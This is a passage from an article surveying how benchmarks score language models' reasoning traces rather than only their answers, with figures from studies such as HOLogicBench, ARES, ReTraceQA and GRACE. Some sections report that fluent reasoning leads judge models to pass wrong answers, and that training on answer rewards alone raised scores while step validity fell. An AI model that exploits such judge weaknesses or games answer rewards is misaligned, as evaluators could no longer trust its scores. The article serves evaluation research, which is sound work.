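Another option is to take away the reference solution and give the judge only the final answer. Zheng and colleagues tried this on their mathematics problems. The judge without a skeleton agreed better with human scores than the judge with one (0.608 compared with 0.436, where 1 is perfect agreement). They suggest that the judge without a skeleton was better at recognising valid alternatives. But their human markers gave up to seven of ten points for the share of skeleton steps that a trace covered, so recognising alternatives would not obviously bring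 a judge's scores closer to theirs. The difference might instead come from HCRS, which counts something else.

*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most thorough approach by having a program list the valid routes to an answer. Its 1,379 problems concern legal rules and university expense claims, and many require reasoning about the rules themselves, such as deciding which of two policies overrides the other. The researchers translated the rules into formal logic and verified the answers with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs.

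A problem can have many derivations of the same answer. Suppose a university pays an expense claim only if it has a receipt, it has been approved and the budget can cover it, and someone submits a claim that meets none of these conditions. Failing any one of them is enough for the claim to be refused, so there are three short derivations of the refusal. A problem with five such claims has 3⁵, or 243, combinations of these derivations. The benchmark's problems average 192 derivations each.

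The program lists minimal derivations, meaning that it drops a derivation if another one uses the same rules with less evidence, or the same rules and evidence in a smaller proof. It keeps derivations that use different rules. Wu and colleagues prove that the program finds every minimal derivation, provided that their formal version of the rules is faithful and the program runs to completion.

They then tested five models on 500 problems, which gave 2,500 outputs. For each output, a text-similarity measure picked up to three of the closest reference derivations. The judge, GPT-6-Luna, compared the output with each of them and gave two sets of labels:

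- Each step in the output is matched, valid but absent from the reference, incorrect or unsupported.
- Each step in the reference is correct, incorrect, unsupported or not covered.

If the judge matches an output step to a reference step, it must also mark that reference step correct and link it back to the output step. The researchers rerun any comparison that breaks this rule. Precision is the share of output steps that match the reference. Coverage is the share of reference steps that the output correctly establishes, which makes it a form of fact recall. Derivation F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

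Suppose an output has ten steps and is compared with two references. The first reference has 20 steps. The output covers 5 of them, so its coverage is 0.25, and 4 of the output's own steps match, so its precision is 0.40. Its F1 is 0.31. The second reference has 12 steps. The output covers 6 of them, and 6 of its own steps match, so its coverage is 0.50, its precision is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.55. The second reference gives the higher F1, so all the output's scores come from that one, and matches with any other reference don't count.

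A further measure covers critical steps, which are those that appear in every reference derivation for the problem. This applies the rule that a fact list should contain only what every correct solution needs, and here a program can find those steps automatically. The results were:

| Average over 500 problems (%) | Correct answer | Precision | Coverage | Derivation F1 | Critical steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
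| MiniMax-M3, with thinking | 69.0 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 67.0 | 35.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 62.4 | 28.7 | 26.9 | 23.9 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 58.2 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.0 | 32.1 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 23.3 |

Gemini-3.1-Flash came within two points of MiniMax-M3 on answers but got far fewer critical steps right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the fewest correct answers but the second-highest score for critical steps. All five models scored within about half a point of each other on BERTScore, a simpler measure that compares the wording of a trace with that of the reference.

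Wu and colleagues publish no joint score, but their table implies an upper limit, because the share of traces that cover every reference step can't be higher than average coverage. MiniMax-M3's joint score on these problems is therefore at most about 31%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash's is at most about 20%. Their retained shares are at most 46% and 30%.

The results do not show that most of the correct answers rested on bad reasoning, because an ordinary explanation of why a claim fails will leave out most of what the reference traces contain. These program-generated traces average about 6,800 tokens across the benchmark because they spell out small logical operations, while the models' outputs average about 445. Even the critical steps include small operations if every derivation needs them. The judge can credit one sentence for several reference steps, but only if the sentence justifies each of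 them.

A separate check supports this more charitable reading. Wu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra look for errors in 320 outputs, 80 of which had correct answers. It found reasoning errors in 12 of those 80, or 15%. The outputs came from four models, only two of which are in the table, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the table's. Still, it suggests that the models left out many more steps than they got wrong.

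Some valid solutions may still lose credit. The judge compares each output with at most three derivations, even when a problem has hundreds, and the similarity measure might not select the best one. The judge also doesn't receive the original problem, so it can't confirm a step that depends on a fact missing from both the output and the reference.

### The text the judge reads

A reasoning model usually writes out its working, which can be long and full of false starts, before it gives a reply. Many developers withhold the working or release only a summary of it. A judge that sees only the reply may mark a complete derivation as incomplete.

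In the pet puzzle, for example, suppose a model works out in private that Ana owns the fish and Ben owns the cat, then replies, "Neither Ana nor Ben can own the dog, so it belongs to Cy." A judge using the original fact list would give the private working full credit but give the reply no credit for either fact.

The benchmarks handle this in different ways:

| Benchmark | Text that the judge reads |
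|---|---|
| *DocPuzzle* | The reply, plus the working for DeepSeek-R1 |
| *MedCaseReasoning* | The working, with no recall score for o3 because OpenAI withholds it |
| *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* | Numbered steps that the prompt asks for after the working |
| *HOLogicBench* | The explanation that accompanies the answer |

In *DocPuzzle*, the judge saw DeepSeek-R1's full working but only o1-preview's reply. This favoured DeepSeek-R1, since a required figure could appear anywhere in its working. o1-preview still scored 3.4 points higher, and its lead might have been larger if the judge had seen the same kind of text from both.

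*MedCaseReasoning* leaves o3, whose working is hidden, out of its reasoning scores. This avoids an unfair comparison, but it leaves the strongest model in the study without a reasoning score. Giving such a model a zero would be worse, because it would treat missing text as a failure to match the reference. In its main results, *HOLogicBench* gives zero on its text-similarity measures to any output without a reasoning trace, though it acknowledges that a step missing from a model's written trace may still have been part of its internal reasoning.

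Zheng and colleagues instead ask every model for a numbered solution in the same format, so the judge reads similar text from each. But the solution may be a cleaned-up account that the model wrote after finding the answer. It can leave out a guess that the original working would have shown, or include a justification the model worked out only afterwards.

Whether to score only a model's reply or its full reasoning depends on the purpose of the test. A doctor who uses a model's diagnosis needs reasons she can read and check, so it is fair to score only the reply and penalize missing reasons. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model could work out those reasons needs to see its full reasoning. If a provider withholds it, the evaluator can at least ask every model to include its main intermediate results in the reply, without naming the results on the reference list.

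## How reliable the checking models are

A judge can misread a short reply or a full reasoning trace. Its sensitivity is the share of entailed facts it credits, and its specificity is the share of missing facts it rejects. Small shortfalls in either compound over a long list of facts. Most published tests of judges cover related tasks, such as finding a faulty step or rating a whole trace, so their results apply only partly here.

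### From similarity to entailment

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes 18 automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. Many of them use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences and are similar for sentences with similar meanings. The similarity of two sentences is (1 + *c*) / 2, where *c* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

Their "Missing Step" score is a precursor of the all-facts score. For each step of the reference solution, it finds the most similar step in the trace, then reports the lowest of these similarities. If the best match for "Ana owns the fish" is 0.95 and the best match for "Ben owns the cat" is 0.60, the trace scores 0.60. One missing fact therefore lowers the score however well the trace covers the others. But similarity is a poor substitute for entailment. For example, "Ben owns the dog" closely resembles "Ben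 owns the cat" but contradicts it. Two of the other scores use a natural language inference model, but only to estimate whether two sentences contradict each other, so a trace that never mentions Ben loses no points on them for the omission.

To test the scores, Golovneva and colleagues planted errors in worked solutions and measured how well each score separated the altered solutions from the originals. They used Somers' *D*, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. The main similarity scores reached between 0.62 and 1.00 on six datasets. On reasoning written by models, in which experts had marked the errors, they reached between 0.34 and 0.82. These figures make the scores look better than they are, because each is the best result over several types of error. They also come only from scores that work without a reference solution, which excludes Missing Step.

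No single cut-off worked across datasets. On one set of science questions, a cut-off of about 0.95 picked out solutions with repeated steps. On another set, the same cut-off would have flagged almost every solution, including the unaltered ones. An evaluator who wanted a yes-or-no answer for each fact would have to choose a new cut-off for every benchmark.

### Errors built on errors

You and colleagues use entailment instead of similarity. Their method, ARES, is designed for traces in which one mistake leads to others. It works as follows:

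1. Take the statements in the problem as the first premises.
2. Ask an entailment model for the probability that these premises entail the trace's first claim.
3. Add the claim to the premises with that same probability. A claim with a probability of 0.8 joins them in about 80% of runs.
4. Do the same for each later claim, using only the premises kept so far in that run.
5. Repeat the whole process many times and average the probabilities for each claim. Mark a claim as an error if its average falls below a threshold.

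For a trace with ten claims, 265 runs are enough to put every average within 0.1 of its exact value with 90% confidence. The exact value is what the method would give after an unlimited number of runs, so the guarantee covers sampling error but not mistakes by the entailment model.

One of their examples is a chain of rules that each turn one symbol into another. The solver starts with D8 and correctly works its way to H3 and then AZ. It next uses a rule from AZ to SG, which doesn't exist, and then a genuine rule from SG to C6. Here are the scores from ARES, from an entailment model that compares each step with all the earlier text, and from an ordinary judge that reads the whole chain at once:

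| Step | Sound? | All earlier text | Ordinary judge | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD to H3 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| H3 to AZ | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| AZ to SG | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SG to C6 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

C6 follows from the earlier text, because that text includes the solver's claim to have SG and the rule from SG to C6 is real. ARES rejects C6 because it has already rejected SG. Using only the problem's own statements as premises also catches the last error, but the model that worked this way rejected the sound step to H3, which takes several rules to derive from scratch. A judge of solution facts faces the same difficulty when a trace reaches a required fact through an invented one.

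You and colleagues tested these methods on PRMBench, which contains mathematical solutions with planted errors, on DeltaBench, which has long reasoning traces on several subjects, and on rule chains of their own. The score is an average of two F1 scores, one for finding sound steps and one for finding unsound ones:

| Test and underlying model | ARES | All earlier text | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
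| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| Rule chains, GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| Rule chains, Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.480 | 0.502 |

The ARES paper states that ARES with GPT-4o-mini has the best score on both PRMBench and DeltaBench, but the ordinary judge is very slightly ahead on PRMBench. With Qwen3-4B, the ordinary judge leads on PRMBench by four points. On DeltaBench with GPT-4o-mini, the ordinary judge was no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones than a judge that gave every step the same label.

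ARES has a large advantage only on the rule chains, which You and colleagues built so that errors would spread. On the other two benchmarks, it scores close to the method that trusts all the earlier text. The researchers say this is because few errors there build on earlier ones, and annotators did not always mark the ones that do. ARES also inherits the weaknesses of its entailment model. Qwen3-4B tended to accept whatever claim came next, and repeating the check does not correct this.

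### How reasoning text sways a judge

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked whether a judge decides better about an answer when it can also read the reasoning. They gave models 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions such as when Toyota first came to the United States. Judges then marked each answer twice, once on its own and once with the reasoning. When Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, 35.6% of them were right. The last two columns below follow from the published rates:

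| Judge (%, without → with reasoning) | All answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 → 93.6 | 57 → 91 | 76 → 99 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 → 56.8 | 32 → 38 | 87 → 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.2 → 52.6 | 48 → 39 | 85 → 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.8 → 8.8 | 2 → 2 | 29 → 21 |

Reading the reasoning led Qwen3-8B to pass nearly every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely passed a wrong answer, but this doesn't show good judgment, because it also rejected most of the right ones. It rejected even more right answers after reading the reasoning. Caution may explain some of these rejections, since the judges were told to pass an answer only if they were sure.

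Claude was also more lenient when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning. Its pass rate rose from 48.8% to 69.8%, and the share of wrong answers it passed rose from about 12% to 63%. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 52.8% to 91.6%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong.

Untidy text had the opposite effect. Adding four true but irrelevant sentences, including one about the Earth's orbit, to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning cut GPT-4o's pass rate from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. When the same sentences came at the end, GPT-4o still passed 39.2%. A judge of solution facts, if it reacted the same way, would reject messy traces that contain all the necessary facts.

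These judges had no reference answer, so they had to decide from their own knowledge whether an answer was right, and fluent reasoning swayed them when they didn't know. A judge with the answer key has much less reason to pass a wrong answer, so the figures in the table shouldn't be read as error rates for benchmarks such as *DocPuzzle*. Tu and colleagues also doubt that a model that can't recognise a right answer can assess the reasoning behind it, since that means checking many intermediate steps. A list of solution facts makes this assessment easier, because the judge only has to decide whether the trace establishes that "Ben owns the cat", not whether it is true. Fluent writing could still make a judge see an inference that isn't there, but the experiment didn't test for that.

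### When the judge knows the answer

Giving a judge the answer key raises the earlier worry that it will credit reasoning just because the answer is right. *SocialMaze* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025) tests models on social puzzles, such as working out from a group's statements which player is the criminal. In a pilot study on one task, a judge given the correct answer rated reasoning from four models. It rated the traces with right answers as consistent and complete, and gave much lower scores to those with wrong answers.

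Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that right answers usually rest on coherent and complete reasoning. That may be true, and some gap is natural because a trace with a wrong answer generally contains a mistake. But a judge that simply marked traces up or down to match their answers would produce the same gap. One could test this by removing the answer key and each trace's final answer, then having the judge rate the same traces again. Xu and colleagues describe their study as limited and list contradiction checks on wrong answers as future work.

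Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, ran into this problem with questions that ask for the best explanation of some evidence, such as a diagnosis. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated traces from three models on several features. It compared some features with the correct explanation and rated others without it:

| Average rating (0 to 1) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
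|---|---|---|
| *Judged against the correct explanation* | | |
| Share of helpful steps | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Correct explanation still under consideration | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| *Judged without it* | | |
| Use of the observations | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Thoroughness in comparing explanations | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Reliance on prior knowledge | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The two largest gaps are in the features that depend on the correct explanation. A judge that has the correct diagnosis is unlikely to count a step toward a wrong one as helpful. Salimi and colleagues say that these gaps "partly restate correctness", and they rely more on the smaller gaps in the other features. They reviewed samples of the judge's output by hand but did not test its accuracy systematically.

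This is less of a problem for lists of solution facts, since most of the facts are not the answer. The risk is greater near the end of a list, where the last fact may be only a small step from the answer. If the answer is right, the judge may mark that fact as present without checking that it is in the reasoning.

Instructions to judge the reasoning separately from the answer don't always prevent mistakes. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026), the judge receives the expected answer and has to mark the reasoning independently of it where possible. Claude passed one trace that placed 18.13 in a range it was too small for, since 18.13 is less than 18.5. A human auditor caught the contradiction. A single case can't show that the expected answer caused the mistake, but it shows that a strong judge with a reference answer can miss an error that takes no expertise to see.

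### What agreement with people shows

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human annotators. *Filtered Reasoning Score* uses GPT-4o-mini as its judge, which receives the correct answer and rates each trace from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In a blind study with 10 annotators and 500 samples, its ratings were within one point of the human ratings 78% of the time. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the judge and the annotators ranked the traces in the same order.

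These are reasonable results for a rating scale, but "within one point" is a loose standard. Two people who picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. A judge that gave every trace a 4 would be within one point whenever the human rating was 3 or more.

Rank correlation has a different weakness, which is that it can be high even if the judge can't tell a complete derivation from a lucky guess among traces with right answers. A joint score needs that distinction. The correlation will be high as long as people and the judge both give high ratings to traces with right answers and low ratings to the rest. The ratings give some grounds for this worry, because three of the four qualities (faithfulness, coherence and utility) have correlations with each other between 0.90 and 0.98. Good traces may well be good in all three ways, or the judge may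 be rating overall quality each time.

Most importantly, an overall rating doesn't show which facts a trace is missing, so a person and the judge can give the same rating while disagreeing about the facts. In the pet puzzle, a person might give a trace 4 out of 5 because it never establishes that Ben owns the cat. The judge might mistakenly credit the trace with that fact but overlook its sentence about Ana's fish, and so also give it 4.

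People also disagree with each other on broad qualities. *SpatialChain* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, reports human agreement of only 0.416 on how complete the reasoning is and 0.443 on how faithful it is, where 1 is perfect. The judge agreed more closely with the human consensus, at 0.643 and 0.574. The paper concludes that the judge does as well as the level of human agreement allows. That reading is generous, because a consensus evens out individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than any one person. The judge also worked from a structured description of the images, which the people saw directly.

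"Does this trace establish that Ben owns the cat?" is a narrower and less subjective question than "How complete is this trace?" It doesn't eliminate disagreement, since Bowman and colleagues' annotators often disagreed even about short pairs of sentences.

### What a benchmark should publish

The most useful check is sensitivity and specificity for individual facts, measured against human labels. A single agreement figure can hide a large difference between the two. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with two annotators on 93.0% of verdicts, averaged over four pass-or-fail criteria. Unusually, it also publishes the full counts for its 500 traces, from which both rates follow:

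| Criterion (%) | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning follows the plan | 94.2 | 97 | 84 |
| Evidence supports the reasoning | 91.6 | 96 | 77 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 96.2 | 98 | 89 |
| Trace cites the right documents | 90.0 | 96 | 71 |

Sensitivity here is the share of traces passed by the annotators that the judge also passed, and specificity is the share of traces failed by the annotators that the judge also failed. On citations, the judge passed 29% of the traces that the annotators had failed. Agreement was still 90% because the annotators had passed most traces. A judge that passed every trace would have agreed with them 77% of the time.

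The error also depends on the model being tested. On citations, people passed 77.4% of these traces and the judge passed 80.6%, a difference of about three points. Suppose the judge had the same error rates on a weaker model, and 40% of that model's traces deserved to pass. It would pass about 96% of the good traces and 29% of the bad ones, for a total of 56%. The weaker model's score would be 16 points too high, and the measured gap between the two models would be about 25 points instead of 37.

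Strong judges can also make one kind of error much more often than the other. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. People had already marked the faulty steps in these solutions. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps it finds and the share of sound steps it leaves alone, so it can't score well by flagging everything or nothing. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus found only 62.5% of the faulty steps, and its score implies that it left about 90% of the sound ones alone.

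For solution facts, people would need to label a sample of trace-fact pairs, including many in which the trace lacks the fact. Evaluators can also create such pairs by taking a complete trace and deleting every sentence that supports one fact, leaving the rest unchanged, including the answer. A good judge should then withdraw credit only for that fact.

A benchmark should report these rates separately for right and wrong answers. Only traces with right answers can add to a joint score, so the judge's mistakes on other traces don't affect it. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 missing facts, 800 of them in traces with wrong answers. The judge rejects 95% of those 800 but only half of the 200 in traces with right answers. Its overall specificity is 86%, but its specificity on the traces that can add to the joint score is only 50%.

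*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives a real example of what pooling can hide, although it concerns whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Most of the traces that people had labelled unfaithful had wrong answers, so automatic detectors could look useful just by predicting which answers were wrong. Among traces with wrong answers, none of these detectors did detectably better than chance. A language-model judge did better overall, scoring 0.782 where 0.5 is chance, but its ratings also partly predicted which answers were wrong, with a score of 0.684.

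The third check is to score the same traces with a second judge, preferably from another developer, and see whether the models rank in the same order. This can expose a checker that measures something unexpected. *Filtered Reasoning Score* compared its judge with a process reward model, which is trained to rate individual steps, and found a correlation of only 0.15 across all traces. The correlation was 0.78 among the traces in which the solvers were most confident.

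Several judges can also work together. In Wang and colleagues' system, each judge lists the defects it finds without seeing the others' lists. Another model then merges the lists, or a moderator runs a debate without seeing the problem or the trace. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, working as a jury, outscored Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of using Opus. The lowest score among Opus, Sonnet and Gemini was 69.5, so the jury probably remained a little below GPT-5.4 on its own. Combining judges helped mostly by finding errors that a single judge had missed.

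Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with careful human labels, because judges can make the same mistakes. Tu and colleagues tried six judges, including models from five developers, and all six passed wrong answers more often when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning for Natural Questions. A second judge from that group would often have passed the same wrong answers as the first.

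## What marking the reasoning does to estimates of model ability

Some studies score the same models twice, once on their answers and once on their reasoning. If the second score requires both the answer and the reasoning to be right, it can't be higher than the first, so a drop alone shows very little. It is more useful to know how large the drop is, which models lose most, and whether the reasoning that lost credit was actually flawed.

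### Small models on commonsense questions

In *ReTraceQA*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on four sets of commonsense questions. CommonsenseQA gives five options for each question, OpenBookQA four and QASC eight. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions.

Three of the researchers first marked 2,421 traces by hand. They knew the correct answers and looked for the first step in each trace that misread the question, made a false claim about the world or drew a bad inference. Asked which colour of car upholstery would be most comfortable in a desert, one model described ecru as almost white, then concluded that it would reflect little heat. Repetition and clumsy wording did not count as errors, and a trace did not have to contain any particular facts, so the marking tested whether the steps were valid, not whether the model recalled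 facts. On 100 traces that all three researchers marked, agreement was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On average across the four datasets, 17.9% of all traces reached the right answer despite a flawed step. Of the traces with right answers, about 30% were flawed, ranging from 24% on CommonsenseQA to 42% on StrategyQA.

The researchers then had a judge, o1-mini, mark new traces from every model on the full question sets. It received the correct answer and accepted a response only if the answer was right and it found no error in the reasoning. These are the averages over the four datasets:

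| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer, no error found (%) | Drop (points) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0 | 67.5 | 13.5 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3 | 63.1 | 13.2 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.4 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.2 | 50.8 | 19.4 | 72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.2 | 53.4 | 14.8 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.9 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 48 |

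The retained share here depends on valid steps instead of solution facts. The paper's abstract says that scores fall "by up to 25%", but the table shows that these are percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B lost 25.6 points, which is 52% of its original score. On StrategyQA alone, its score fell 33.6 points, from 53.7% to 20.1%.

The smallest models lost the most points, so marking the reasoning widened the gap between the best and worst models from 32 points to 44. The top two and bottom two kept their places, but the middle three reversed their order. Phi-4-mini rose from fifth to third, and Qwen2.5-3B fell from third to fifth. These three were only about two points apart when scored on answers, so a modest difference in the quality of their reasoning was enough to reorder them.

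The judge wrongly rejected some traces and wrongly accepted others. It rejected 15% to 23% of the hand-marked traces that people had approved, depending on the dataset. It caught 89.8% of the flawed traces overall, but many of those had wrong answers, which are easy to reject with the answer key. If it rejected every trace with a wrong answer, it caught only about 45% of the flawed traces with right answers on CommonsenseQA, and 67% to 79% on the other datasets.

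These mistakes nearly cancel out. On the same assumption, the judge would accept about 68% of the right answers in the hand-marked sample, while people accepted 70%. The average drop in the table is therefore believable. The differences between models may be too small, because wrongful rejections lower scores most for models with many sound traces, and wrongful approvals raise them most for models with many flawed ones.

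### Justifying multiple-choice answers

Zhang and Nguyen, in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, a 2025 workshop paper from Amazon Web Services (AWS), required 21 models to explain their answers to multiple-choice questions. They used 448 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test of biology, physics and chemistry, and 500 practice questions for AWS technical certificates. They report an answer score, which is ordinary accuracy, an explanation score, which is the share of correct answers that came with an acceptable explanation, and a full score, which gives credit for a question only if the model managed both. Here are some of the results:

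| Model | GPQA answer (%) | GPQA explanation (%) | GPQA full (%) | AWS answer (%) | AWS explanation (%) | AWS full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 82 | 51.1 | 83.8 | 89 | 74.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 54.0 | 81 | 43.8 | 88.8 | 81 | 72.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49.1 | 61 | 30.1 | 74.0 | 75 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9 | 46 | 22.5 | 70.4 | 36 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4 | 54 | 21.7 | 68.8 | 60 | 41.4 |
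| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38.4 | 42 | 16.3 | 77.0 | 55 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 19 | 4.0 | 42.8 | 29 | 12.2 |

The GPQA explanation scores in this table are the full scores divided by the answer scores. The published explanation scores are inconsistent with the other two columns, apparently because the paper swapped the figures for two versions of the prompt.

For all 21 models, the full score was lower than the answer score, by 10 to 26 points on GPQA (18 on average) and by 9 to 45 points on the AWS questions (26 on average).

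Rankings changed more on the AWS questions than on GPQA, where the top four models kept the same order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the most correct answers on the AWS questions, but Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest full score. Llama 3.3 70B fell from ninth place to fourteenth. Its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, answered slightly fewer questions correctly but had a full score 16 points higher.

A gap that large between two versions of one model may partly reflect how they write explanations. Zhang and Nguyen told the models to use at most four or five sentences. On conceptual questions, those sentences also had to explain why the other options were wrong, so a model could fail by using them all on the right option. The judge did not require that explanation on calculation questions.

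Examples of good explanations helped some models. When the prompt included five worked examples with the official reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B's full score on GPQA rose from 22.5% to 29.9%, while its answer score rose by less than a point. Claude 3.5 Haiku's full score rose from 16.3% to 21.0%, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The examples may have shown these models how to write explanations that score well, but they probably didn't teach them much chemistry. Most of the larger models changed little, and some smaller ones did worse. Zhang and Nguyen suggest that the long examples distracted the smaller models.

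The judges may also have biased the scores, because each marked its own explanations as well as those of other models. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the GPQA explanations and Claude Sonnet 3.7 marked the AWS ones. The four models with the highest full scores on both tests were all Claude Sonnet models. The judges did not favour every Claude model, since Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 34.6 points on the AWS questions, the third-largest drop. Zhang and Nguyen don't report a comparison with human markers, so the size of any bias is unknown.

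Scores for the quality of an argument can reorder models even more. *TRACE* (2026) rates traces using a method based on Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%, but their quality scores were 0.581 and 0.582. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest quality score, 0.641, but was third on accuracy. Quality scores and accuracy are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not show how far accuracy overstates ability.

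### Flawed steps that end in right answers

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied reasoning from supplied documents. Ten models answered questions from four datasets, and annotators marked 2,044 steps in 437 of the models' traces. A step counts as "unfaithful" if the documents neither support nor imply it. This label measures a form of step validity and does not measure fact recall or show what caused the answer. Two people marked each trace independently, with an agreement of 0.82, and a fifth annotator helped settle disagreements.

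| Dataset | Task | Unfaithful steps (%) | Traces with an unfaithful step that still reached the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Linking facts across several passages | 44.0 | 51.6 for both datasets together |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Linking and comparing facts across passages | 49.0 | |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from civil service exams | 29.4 | 47.3 for both datasets together |
| ReClor | Logic questions from admissions tests | 30.8 | |

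Overall, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step ended in the right answer. This figure alone isn't enough to calculate a joint score or the share of right answers with flawed reasoning, because both also depend on how many traces are flawed. Suppose a model writes 100 traces, and half of its flawed traces and all of its sound ones reach the right answer. If 60 traces are flawed, 30 of the 70 right answers have flawed reasoning, or 43%. If 20 are flawed, the share is 10 out of 90, or 11%.

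The traces were also unusually hard to mark. Pham and colleagues chose them because three judge models had disagreed about them, so the percentages do not estimate how often models make such errors in ordinary use. For comparison, in Molfese and colleagues' hand-marked sample, about 31% of the flawed traces reached the right answer, but those traces came from different models and questions.

Some of the flaws would not trouble a reader. In one trace, the model had to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team was based. It stated that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true but not in the documents, so the step counted as unfaithful. In another, the question concerned the principle that knowingly selling a defective item as sound is fraud. The model first accepted that a man had committed fraud by selling his bicycle, though he knew very little about its condition.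 In the next step it noted that he had not known about the fault, and it then answered correctly. An evaluator who scored the model's final position would accept that correction.

The rate of unfaithful steps also varied by model. It averaged 23.8% for three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters and 43.7% for five with 7 to 14 billion. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 58.1%. Larger models generally did better, as in *ReTraceQA*.

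A training experiment gives a more direct reason to distrust gains in answer scores alone. Pham and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Rewarding only its answers raised its answer score on the multi-passage questions from 17.7 to 39.1, but lowered the share of steps that a judge accepted from 67.7% to 63.6%. A second judge found a similar fall. When they also rewarded valid steps, the answer score reached 40.1 and the share of accepted steps rose to 74.6%. Training on answers alone also lowered the share for a model with 8 billion parameters, but not for one with 4 billion.

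### When reasoning scores higher than answers

The gap can also be in the opposite direction if a study scores reasoning separately. *The Riddle Riddle* uses 30 pairs of questions. In one genuine riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

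Each model answered every question ten times, with a one-sentence explanation and with any extended reasoning mode switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the answer was right and whether the model had looked for a trick or taken the question literally. The reasoning score is the share of responses that took the approach the question required:

| Model | Genuine riddles: answer (%) | Genuine riddles: reasoning (%) | Altered riddles: answer (%) | Altered riddles: reasoning (%) |
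|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 30.1 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 92.4 | 48.3 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 46.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 43.5 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 54.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 91.8 | 51.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1 | 86.3 | 53.4 | 63.9 |

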